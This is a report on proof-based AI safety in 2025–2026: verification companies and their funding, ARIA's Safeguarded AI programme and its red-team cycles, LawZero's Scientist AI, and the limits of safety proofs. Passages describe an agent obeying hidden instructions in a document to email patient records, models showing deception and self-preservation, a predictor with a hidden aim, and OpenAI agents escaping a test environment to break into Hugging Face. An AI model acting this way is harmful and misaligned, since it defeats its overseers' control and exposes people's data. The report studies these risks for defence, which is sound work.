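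Published research on translation gives reasons for caution. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of the agent's statements as well formed, but the agent produced faithful ones only 60.5 per cent of the time. Commercial products may do better because a refund policy is far simpler than graduate mathematics, but customers tend to write less carefully than mathematicians stating a theorem. Having another AI check the translation only partly helps. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

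Harmonic's best-known figure for software is the 96.8 per cent it says Aristotle scored on VERINA, a benchmark of small Lean programs with specifications. The score counts both proofs and disproofs. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) explains that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements (about 85 per cent) and disproved another 23 (about 12 per cent) by finding counterexamples. It's fair to count disproofs as successes, and these are useful because they show how often specialists write false statements about short programs.

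Some of the sales material promises much more. Harmonic says Aristotle works by "eliminating hallucinations". Menlo Ventures, the main investor in Axiom's latest funding round, calls hallucination and unsafe code permanent features of language models and says "Axiom is the company that solves this." A proof checker removes invalid reasoning from the finished product, but a model can still invent a condition, such as x being a natural number, or misunderstand a fact, such as what a customer did to a box.

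### Who pays for proofs

Investors have put about $490 million into six of these companies in the funding rounds below. The figures for Axiom's two rounds come from Sacra's *Axiom Math* and SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). The figure for Theorem comes from VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*.

| Company | Started with | Funding | Evidence or customers |
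|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | Mathematics | $120m in November 2025, at a value of $1.45bn | Olympiad proofs, bugs in PHP, product on sale |
| Axiom | Mathematics | $64m in October 2025 and $200m in March 2026, at a value of $1.6bn | Journal papers with proof certificates |
| &Truth | Code | $70m in October 2026 | No public product or customer at launch |
| Pramaana Labs | AI answers | $27m in June 2026 | Plans to start with regulated work |
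| Theorem | Code | $6m seed round | No-crash proofs for 123 libraries, with Anthropic |
| Sequent | Code | $2.2m in November 2026 | Curve, a paying customer |

Almost four fifths of the money went to the two companies that started with mathematics. The two smallest companies in the table have some of the clearest results about software already in use. Sacra reported that Axiom had no revenue when it raised money in early 2026, so its valuation reflects what investors expect customers to want.

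*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the main reason to expect demand for formal verification. AI makes proofs cheaper and also produces more code than people can review. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have a person review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. The Lean bugs of 2026 showed that this was too optimistic, but they don't affect the economic argument.

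The American company Galois adds that AI helps attackers too. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes how attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, home to more than five million people. If attackers can find bugs this easily, the owner of a water system gains more from a component that provably lacks a whole class of bugs than from faster repairs. But a water company may still not buy the proof, because many of the people who would suffer from an attack do not choose the software, whereas Curve's depositors can take their money elsewhere.

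Sceptics reply that most software has no exact standard of correctness. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct," Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times in *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). The article's example is a social media service, which has to cope with millions of unpredictable users.

A company that competes on the number of programs it verifies will naturally choose properties that are easy to prove, such as "the program never crashes." That property means the same thing for every library, so an AI can prove it thousands of times without anybody asking what each library is for. Proving that a program does what its users need requires long conversations with the users, and nobody can automate all of them. HASH's interviews with more than 80 supply-chain professionals for ARIA show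 how slow that work is.

Easy proofs are still worth buying because many serious attacks start with a memory error, and a proof that a library has none rules out such attacks through that library. The harm comes from labelling a product "verified AI". An AI agent whose code provably never crashes might still delete a customer's records because it misunderstood an instruction, and a manager who trusted the label might have stopped checking. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by stating the limit on input size and the assumed model of the computer. Buyers can ask other suppliers for the same things: the exact theorem, the list of assumptions, and the files needed to rerun the check.

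AI is also changing the market for expert labour. In 2025 Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complicated proof steps on its own but needed an expert to act as its "project manager". General models have since taken over much of that role on well-defined tasks, so companies that sell only proofs now compete with subscriptions to these models. Help with deciding what to prove is harder to replace, which is presumably why &Truth wants a specification factory as well as a faster prover.

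### Safety aims and what enforces them

Several of these companies have links to AI safety. &Truth says its money came from "AI safety and venture capital leaders" but does not name them. Theorem's investors include SAIF and Halcyon, two funds that back AI safety work. Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, co-led Sequent's funding round. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Kumar studied how AI systems satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its point, which is also the main danger when an AI proves that something meets a weak specification.

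Harmonic aims instead for what it calls "mathematical superintelligence", AI that reasons better and makes fewer factual errors. Customers would benefit, but people who fear losing control of AI are worried about very capable systems, including those whose reasoning is valid.

A founder's interests and an investor's reputation do not bind a company, since founders leave and investors sell their shares. &Truth has also registered as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This protects directors who refuse a profitable but harmful contract. It does less to compel them to refuse, because in general only shareholders can sue over the public purpose.

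Open publication is harder to reverse. &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open source, and competitors and critics can then keep using those versions even if the company changes its mind. Sergey said that trust should rest on "independently checkable proof, not any company's word, including ours". That is a good standard, and outsiders will be able to apply it when &Truth publishes its first proofs.

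&Truth also has a close tie to Lean, the software that would check its proofs. Sebastian Ullrich, who helped design the current version of Lean, has become the company's "Chief Lean Officer" while keeping a role at the Lean FRO (Ullrich, 2026). De Moura had warned against letting one company supply both the AI that writes code and the system that verifies it. &Truth does not own Lean, and anyone can recheck a Lean proof with a separate program such as nanoda, so Ullrich's two jobs do not let the company pass off a bad proof, but they could affect which improvements to Lean come first. Customers who do not want to depend on Lean have alternatives for now, since Theorem's project with Anthropic used Rocq and Sequent uses HOL4.

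## Safeguarded AI after its change of course, November 2025 to December 2026

ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine learning award after only two conversations, according to an interview Dalrymple gave to ARIA. In the first, Dalrymple mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop it at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could, but quickly agreed. The chief executive then approved the decision on a call.

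The programme changed course because general AI was advancing so quickly. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable at release than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, showed the same trend. The winning organization would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027 on AI that writes models, trains controllers and finds proofs. Dalrymple now expected many of these abilities to appear in ordinary models anyway.

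This was a good prediction for proofs, since general coding agents have overtaken specialised provers on tasks from real software. There is much less evidence that a general model can write a trustworthy world model of a power grid. The cancellation also ended the plan for a secure laboratory run by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and better commercial models don't replace such a laboratory.

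### A founding hypothesis fails

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of physical-world applications, for which it had planned about £8.4 million. The existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few.

ARIA had designed the gatekeeper assuming that the most capable AI would be too dangerous to release. According to ARIA, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If a grid operator can rent a powerful model, a gatekeeper has to compete with that model on price and convenience. However, the hypothesis was a prediction about what companies would release, so its failure doesn't show that releasing such models is safe.

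Ammann added another reason in May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first thesis had relied on such an agreement to stop countries and companies from racing.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit and later awarded £22 million for cybersecurity. With the original budgets for the work ARIA kept, these sums would add up to about £70 million, but ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million. If £59 million is right, either some of the earlier money was not spent or part of the £18 million was used for cybersecurity.

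### Who directs the programme

Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in early 2026, after almost three years as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, because a deadline makes them bolder and quicker to drop failing work. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Kathleen Fisher, who had conceived HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive that February, but the programme had already begun to shift towards verified software.

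It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA's website listed Ammann as programme director on 15 October 2026. By 2 December, the programme's staff list no longer included Ammann and named no director. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page on small speculative grants still had a section called "Nora's portfolio" that day. The missing entry could mean another handover or only an edit to the page. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who had defended the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI paper against Dickson's criticism, is now the science and technology lead.

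### A toolkit for fleets of AI agents

The second thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, addresses the problem that people cannot check software as fast as AI agents can write it. Agents can write more in an hour than a team of people used to write in months. Ammann wants a toolkit that lets many agents write models, programs and proofs together while a small team of people directs and audits them.

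The agents would use the shared modelling language that ARIA had planned from the start. For the vaccine store, the language would have to combine a temperature that changes continuously, staff who open the door at random, and a controller that acts in discrete steps. Ammann wants as few restrictions as possible on what the language can describe. A system may have infinitely many possible states, so long as a sequence of limited regions covers them all, a property called σ-compactness. Temperature has this property because the ranges from −1 to 1 degree, −2 to 2 degrees and so on cover every possible value.

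The toolkit's second component is a store for everything the agents write. Programmers usually keep their work as text, and a system such as Git automatically combines two people's changes if they edited different places. This can go wrong when the work includes proofs. For example, one agent might prove that a program never writes past the end of its memory, assuming that messages are at most 1,500 bytes long. If another agent then raises the limit to 9,000 bytes in a different file, Git combines the changes, and nobody notices that the proof no longer holds until someone reruns it.

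Ammann's store would accept a theorem only with a proof that the store had checked. When the second agent tried to raise the limit, the store would recheck only the proofs that depend on that limit. The memory proof would fail, so the store would reject the change and report which condition the change broke. Every theorem in the store would be true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound, but it might not be the theorem that was needed.

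Checking has to be fast because agents work by trial and error. If 1,000 agents each submit one proof a minute and a check takes a second, a single checker completes 60 checks a minute and the queue grows by 940 proofs. Seventeen checkers in parallel would keep up. Ammann also wants each agent to work on its own copy of the store and share its changes later, so that none has to wait for the network. Combining copies then takes more work, because two copies may each contain only valid proofs but assume different message limits, in which case the store has to check the affected proofs again.

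People would use a third set of tools to audit specifications and assumptions. These tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct people to the most important decisions. For the hospital robot, such a tool might show that a robot without brakes would pass Lean's check. Other tools would help experts put unwritten knowledge into words, a need HASH's interviews had made clear. This may be the hardest part of the toolkit to get right, because no kernel can check whether a tool has shown a reviewer everything important.

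Ammann also wants proofs that one organization can safely accept from another. A regulator has to know that a proof applies to the software in use, even though the vendor may want to keep the code secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, could help, but Ammann expects adapting them to take more research.

By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for the toolkit. In December ARIA still said it was "building and testing" the toolkit. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the theory teams are to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages, due in September 2026. In August, ARIA listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and the other seven as closed.

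Some of the supporting research is public. In April Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof about each part of a system assumes limits on its neighbours' behaviour and guarantees limits on the part's own behaviour. This could make large systems such as power grids more manageable, because an AI could look for a certificate for one part at a time. ARIA also funds Metron, a set of test problems that Galois is developing with Kestrel Institute and the company Kry10 to find where AI's reasoning about code fails.

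### The case for cybersecurity

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once travelled over dedicated wires. A verified device at each end could protect the connection without replacing the equipment behind it. Results also come sooner in software than in a power grid, which matters because the programme ends in 2027.

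Ammann makes a more general argument in her call for proposals, published on 20 May 2026. Attackers have the advantage today because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. But an attack over a network consists of sending bits to a program, so if a proof covers every sequence of bits the program could receive, attackers have no harmful input left to find.

The argument covers only attacks classed as "pure cyber" in the call, which exclude those that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with a supplier's products or measure a device physically. According to the call, pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the damage.

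The call values a complete solution at a trillion pounds a year or more, but this figure is unreliable. It depends on estimates that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020 and, if the trend continued, £10 trillion in 2025, roughly a tenth of world output. The call's examples are more convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

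### Six weeks to build, one to attack

ARIA offered £20 million in total. Each "blue team", which builds and verifies software, could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. A single red team could receive £2 million to £3 million to attack the results. No organization may take both roles. ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. There is time for about seven cycles before the projects end in November 2027, so computing could cost £1.4 million, or about half of a typical award.

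In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties while the red team watches. The red team then attacks the component for a week and reports every attempt, with the files needed to reproduce any that succeeded. In the eighth week, the builders study the report and agree with ARIA on their next target.

This is a clear improvement on the original plan, under which nobody could have tested the whole workflow until 2027. It also lets ARIA set harder targets as AI improves. But one week is short for an attack. The HACMS red team had six weeks, although the new team can prepare during the building phase and has much better AI.

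Teams keep the rights to their software but must publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders can see exactly what a "verified" component guarantees. If a team takes no steps to get its component into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

### The eight projects

ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams but chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. ARIA says the projects involve both software and hardware, and that their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

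The call describes six possible targets in detail. They are examples for applicants, not a list of funded projects, but they show what ARIA expects a team to prove.

| Component | What the attacker may do | Property to prove | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that manages a WireGuard private network | Enrol a false device or take over a real one | Devices can find and reach only what the access policy allows, even after keys change or access ends | The encrypted tunnel and the issuing of identities |
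| Server for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer | Send any data without logging in | Bad data cannot corrupt memory, and a session opens only after a valid login | The cryptography and the operating system |
| Server for TLS, which protects web connections | Control the whole network | Both sides use the strongest settings they share, and nobody can fake a login | Certificate checks, hardware and timing |
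| Output filter for an AI model | Control the model itself | Every output passes through every check | Whether the checks are any good |
| Proof-checking kernel | Submit specially made false proofs | The kernel accepts only what follows from its axioms | The programs and AI that write the proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | Control an agent | An agent can use only the tools and data it has permission for | What an agent does with its permissions |

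Several of these are much harder than proving that a program never crashes. A proof about an SSH server, for example, has to cover every order in which events can happen. The "regreSSHion" bug of 2024 could give an attacker complete control of a machine if a timer interrupted the most widely used SSH server at a bad moment.

The runtime for AI agents is closest to the programme's original purpose. It would use capabilities, as the seL4 microkernel does. Suppose a hospital's agent is allowed to read one ward's records and message its staff. If the agent reads a document with hidden instructions to email the records to a stranger, it may try to obey, but the runtime would block the email because the agent holds no capability for outside addresses. The agent could still tell a nurse the wrong dose, because it is allowed to message staff.

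Permissions can also combine in unexpected ways. If the first agent is allowed to write to a second, and the second is allowed to send outside email, the records can leave the hospital in two steps. The runtime would not prevent this, since each step is permitted. But the call requires the graph of capabilities to show every way an agent can affect anything else, so a simple program could follow the links and warn the hospital before the agents start work.

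If ARIA kept to its timetable, the first cycle began on 1 September 2026, the red team attacked in mid-October, and the cycle ended on 27 October. On that schedule, the teams would be finishing their second building phase in early December. Which part of the system the red team breaks will matter more than how often it succeeds. If it breaks the component in a way the proof was supposed to rule out, the proof checker or the specification is probably at fault. If it gets in through the operating system, the proof may be correct but cover too little.

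According to the call, the red team was expected to deal with three to five blue teams at once. If all eight projects are blue teams, the red team will have far more to attack each week, and its failure to break a component will be weaker evidence that the component is secure.

ARIA has also opened a second round. According to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, the deadline was 31 October and ARIA would notify applicants on 30 November. Under the notice, ARIA may make no awards in a given round. On 2 December the programme's page still gave the number of cybersecurity projects as eight.

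### How to judge the programme by the end of 2027

| Date | What should exist |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | A complete definition of the modelling language |
| About February 2027 | Results from three cycles, with an interim milestone and a workshop |
| August–September 2027 | Finished platform software |
| End of November 2027 | Verified components, the red team's reports and a final showcase |
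| End of 2027 | A toolkit that others can use and maintain |

The call describes adoption as the programme's "ultimate test of success". Fifteen months is very little time to persuade operators of critical infrastructure to install new software, so it would already be a good result if an operator signed an agreement to try a component on a real network, or if a company accepted verified code into a widely used program it maintains. If a component withstood every attack but nobody installed it, the programme would mostly have confirmed what HACMS had already shown.

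The cybersecurity projects will provide little evidence of how well the toolkit works. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* invites teams to use whatever AI and tools they can get, so they may well succeed with Lean and a commercial coding agent instead. This protects the projects from delays elsewhere in the programme, but it means the toolkit needs its own test, such as a team outside the programme using it to verify something that existing tools cannot handle.

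The toolkit also needs an owner, because the machine learning organization that was meant to take over the platform's code will no longer be created. Ammann is still working out who will maintain the code, document it and set its standards. If nobody has agreed to do this by mid-2027, much of the money spent on the platform may be wasted.

### Did ARIA give up its original aim?

In 2024 Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said that a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA (2024)). The programme now concentrates on verified software, which its first plan left out, and no longer seeks an agreement to use the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. The wider research area was called Mathematics for Safe AI in June 2026 and Trust Everything, Everywhere by October.

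ARIA argues that society can be made more resilient to dangerous AI even if nobody restrains the AI itself. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* similarly argues that safeguards against misuse help with the most advanced models, but that society also needs its own protection. It also predicts that better AI will remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to formal verification.

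Under this approach, a water company that installs a verified gateway is immediately safer, whatever AI developers in other countries do. This is a major advantage over the original plan, which depended on trust between rivals, as Dalrymple's game showed.

But resilience of this kind covers only part of the danger. A verified gateway doesn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to open it, or from helping somebody make a pathogen. The change of course also removed the most important test of guaranteed safe AI, whether people can describe a physical system well enough for a proof about it to be useful. This problem largely doesn't arise with software, because a program's text is exact, so even complete success in cybersecurity would not answer Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds's main objections. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and has said there may be another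 applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that year.

It is also unclear whether this work needs public money. ARIA is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it. Since it published the call, Anthropic and Theorem have released their no-crash proofs, and &Truth has raised about two and a half times ARIA's £22 million. These companies have less reason to pay for proving a difficult property of free software, publishing the specification, or having an independent team try to break the result. ARIA's eight projects will add most if they keep to these targets, even when an easier proof would look better at the final showcase.

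## How proof-based programmes relate to mainstream alignment research, 2025–2026

ARIA gave up building its own AI because Dalrymple expected the leading companies' ordinary models to acquire many of the same abilities. Those companies try to make their models behave as intended through training, testing, monitoring and interpretability (working out what happens inside a network). Most alignment research uses these methods, and very little of it involves proof. Song and colleagues say that scientists still largely do not understand what goals, if any, today's models have, so in practice the research concerns behaviour.

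### Money and people

It is hard to say how much larger the mainstream field is, because much of the work happens inside AI companies, which generally don't publish separate budgets for it. Grants to outside researchers are easier to compare. DARPA's AI Forge, whose agenda calls mostly for evidence rather than proof, offers $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. ARIA's eight proof-based cybersecurity projects receive an average of £2.75 million each, so a proof-based project can be at least as well funded as a mainstream one. But grant figures leave out computing power and access to unreleased models, which companies can give their own staff.

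Totals for proof-based work can also mislead. Most of the $490 million invested in six verification companies pays for proving theorems and checking customers' software, and the $41 million donated for Lean and related mathematics was largely meant to help mathematicians. ARIA's £59 million is a better measure of what a funder will spend on proof as a safety method, though much of it now goes to verified software. Shallow Review's estimate of 10 to 100 full-time researchers in guaranteed safe AI is imprecise but suggests a small field.

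### Where the Singapore Consensus puts proof

More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the Singapore Consensus at a conference on 26 April 2025. It divides safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. "Guaranteed safety by design" is one of six topics it lists under designing and building a system, alongside robustness, honesty and the choice of training data. Song and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so they treat proof as an addition to other methods rather than a replacement.

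They describe three ways to get such guarantees: turning part of what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from verified parts, starting with the hardware. Their example for the first is a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't program the image processing they use to recognise their mother. Verified code may likewise capture only part of what an AI knows. Song and colleagues count this as a way of limiting the AI's abilities, which could make it safer but also less useful.

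Three of the eight people on the planning committee, Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, had co-written "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", so the topic's inclusion is unsurprising. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed, in a personal capacity. Their participation suggests that people at the leading companies consider proof a legitimate line of research, but not that they expect it to work on their models.

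The document also cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. A proof checker can still be much simpler than the AI it checks, because it can reject any plan that lacks a valid proof without having to understand the plan. The difficult work then falls to whoever must find a useful plan with a valid proof.

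### LawZero and its money

Bengio announced the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviours, including deception and self-preservation. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. Tallinn's firm has also invested in Sequent, and Schmidt Sciences paid for Atlas Computing's specification tool, so some donors support both proof-based work and alternatives to it. The Gates Foundation later gave LawZero a major grant, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero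 as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

In September 2026, a few months before LawZero's initial funding was due to run out, Canada and Germany committed a much larger sum, up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Even half of that would exceed ARIA's whole budget for Safeguarded AI.

The total is a poor guide to how many researchers LawZero can hire, because part of it will go to computers. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The Canadian and German governments also have industrial aims. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) reports that they had just formed an alliance to reduce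 their dependence on foreign technology when they named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in February 2026.

### An AI that predicts but does not act

LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people makes it "care" about the effects of its answers, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

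The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) begin by changing the training data. If a manufacturer says that its drug is harmless, an ordinary language model trained on that sentence learns to produce similar ones. LawZero would instead record that the manufacturer made the claim on a certain date, and treat "the drug is harmless" as a separate statement that may or may not be true.

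The Predictor should then weigh the claim as evidence. Suppose half of all new drugs are harmless, and manufacturers call a drug harmless in 95 per cent of cases when it is and 80 per cent when it isn't. After the claim, the probability that the drug is harmless is

(0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

The claim barely changes the estimate because manufacturers would probably make it anyway. If the same claim came from a laboratory that wrongly clears only 5 per cent of harmful drugs, the probability would rise to 0.95.

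The second part of the design is "consequence invariance", which means that the effects of the Predictor's answers never influence its training. If developers rewarded a model whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true, it might learn to announce that a healthy bank was about to fail, because customers would then withdraw their money and cause the failure. A Predictor trained only to explain a fixed set of data gets no such reward. The rule also covers the choice between trained models, so a company that trained ten Predictors and kept the one its customers liked best would break it.

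Ordinary code around the Predictor handles searches, tools and other actions. Before this code releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. An increase in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69, and an increase from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion raises them by almost the same amount. A single threshold may therefore be too lax for common harms or too strict for rare ones.

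LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the risk of each action an agent proposes and block those that are too dangerous.

### What LawZero has proved

LawZero's main result so far is a July 2026 theorem that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. The argument is that a Predictor with a hidden aim would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In a simplified version, a disaster requires 40 separate underestimates, each of which happens by accident with probability 1/10. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰.

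The chance is far higher if one cause can produce all 40 errors. The theorem therefore assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among all the networks that training could produce, and that training doesn't steer towards them. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to believe both assumptions, and consequence invariance is a good reason to believe the second, but they have not shown that either holds for a real network. They specify what the software that rewrites the training data must do, but have not finished an algorithm that does it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), they also propose experiments to test their assumptions.

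LawZero's theorem differs from the proofs that ARIA wanted. A proof certificate covers one particular controller, and anyone can check it. LawZero's theorem concerns the probability that a training method will turn out well, so it gives the owner of a trained Predictor no way to check whether that Predictor is one of the rare bad ones. People could also read and correct the world model in ARIA's gatekeeper, whereas much of the Predictor's knowledge is inside a neural network. LawZero accepts these weaker guarantees in return for a system that could judge harms nobody has managed to specify mathematically.

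The theorem also covers only one danger, a Predictor that develops aims of its own. If the training data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will underestimate it and the guardrail will let the action through. The theorem does not cover such honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger agents built around the Predictor. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a few lines of code can turn a question-answering AI into an agent applies here too, especially since LawZero is now working on such agents.

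LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the Predictor, because its training objective penalises both mistakes and lies. But the design rules out rewarding a model for what its actions achieve, and developers use such rewards to make today's agents good at long tasks. A company might therefore find Scientist AI honest and accurate but still prefer a more capable agent.

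### Who thinks proof is necessary

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof is the only way to control an AI more intelligent than people. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) similarly argue that engineers should design software containing AI agents so that they can prove it safe before deploying it, because passing tests, however many, can't rule out attacks nobody has tried. But Kang and Kim use "assurance" in an all-or-nothing sense, and a regulator who would accept a one-in-a-million risk may be satisfied with strong evidence.

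Bengio has moved towards a different answer since joining ARIA's programme in 2024. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In January 2026 he said this research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

Bengio had changed his mind before. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that until ChatGPT appeared, he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. His new optimism also concerns his own work, so LawZero's experiments will be better evidence than its founder's confidence.

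Dalrymple also became willing to rely on commercial models instead of an AI kept in a secure laboratory. This makes proofs cheaper, but the programme now depends on how AI companies train their models.

Others, including Ammann, now value proof mainly for software and infrastructure, because engineers can specify exactly what a network gateway must never do, while nobody can yet specify what it means for a model to have good aims. This is the best-supported position because it matches what people have proved so far.

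Proof research also employs some people who could otherwise be testing models or building monitors. The loss to mainstream research is small, because at most about 100 people work full-time on guaranteed safe AI, and many of them are specialists in category theory or program verification who might not otherwise work on alignment. Bengio's appeal to safety-minded researchers to leave the leading companies could draw away far more people. If many left, the companies would have fewer staff to make their models trustworthy, including the models that now write most of the proofs.

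### Does incompleteness rule out safety proofs?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case, however much computing power it has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

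In Hasan's theorem, x is a record of one situation, the AI's response to it and the safety policy, and P(x) means that the response obeys the policy. Hasan assumes a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. For every large enough n, this system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the system could prove such a statement with n equal to one million. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print its x. The program might take 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen to store the number one million. It would therefore be a description of x about 10,000 bits long, although the system had proved that x has no description shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

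The argument is sound, but Hasan draws too strong a conclusion from it. The theorem rules out proving that a case is both safe and complex, but not proving that a complex case is safe. Suppose the hospital robot must never exceed 2 metres per second, and the record contains a million irregular speeds. A checker can compare each speed with the limit to prove that the robot complied, even if it cannot prove that the record is complex.

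For some policies about an unlimited future, such as "this program never sends the file", no general method can decide for every program whether it complies, as Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies. Any sound formal system will therefore fail to prove some safe programs safe. Engineers can still write programs that they can prove safe, as the seL4 developers did. A gatekeeper that rejects a safe controller for lack of a proof loses the benefit of that controller but does not cause an accident.

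Hasan recommends that an AI attach a proof to each of its outputs, much as Tegmark and Omohundro wanted programs to carry proofs. This is sensible, but it works only if the output can be proved safe, which Hasan's stronger conclusion rules out.

### Four conditions behind any safety proof

Kang and Kim also argue that even after a verifier accepts a safety proof, the proof guarantees the deployed system's safety only if four conditions hold, none of which the proof itself establishes.

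| Condition | What can happen if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts an invalid proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel |
| The mathematical theory is consistent | A valid proof leads to a false statement | None known in Lean's theory |
| The definitions capture what people mean by safety | The theorem is true but concerns the wrong property | A sorting program that returns an empty list |
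| The model matches the deployed system | The model is safe but the system is not | The package registry in OpenAI's test environment |

Lean's developers have continued to find problems of the first kind. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems, which OpenAI had found by having AI attack the kernel. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove "False" in two different ways.

The second condition is weaker than it may appear. If a theory is consistent, its safety theorems are true even if it is wrong about other things. Suppose a theory proved that the robot never hits anyone in the model, but in some run of the model it does. Anyone could calculate that run step by step, and the theory could prove the result. It would then prove both that the robot never hits anyone and that it does, so it would be inconsistent. This reasoning assumes that the theory includes basic arithmetic and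 that a program can recognise a collision in any finite run.

The last condition failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The environment had a software package registry. OpenAI's tests treated it only as a source of packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

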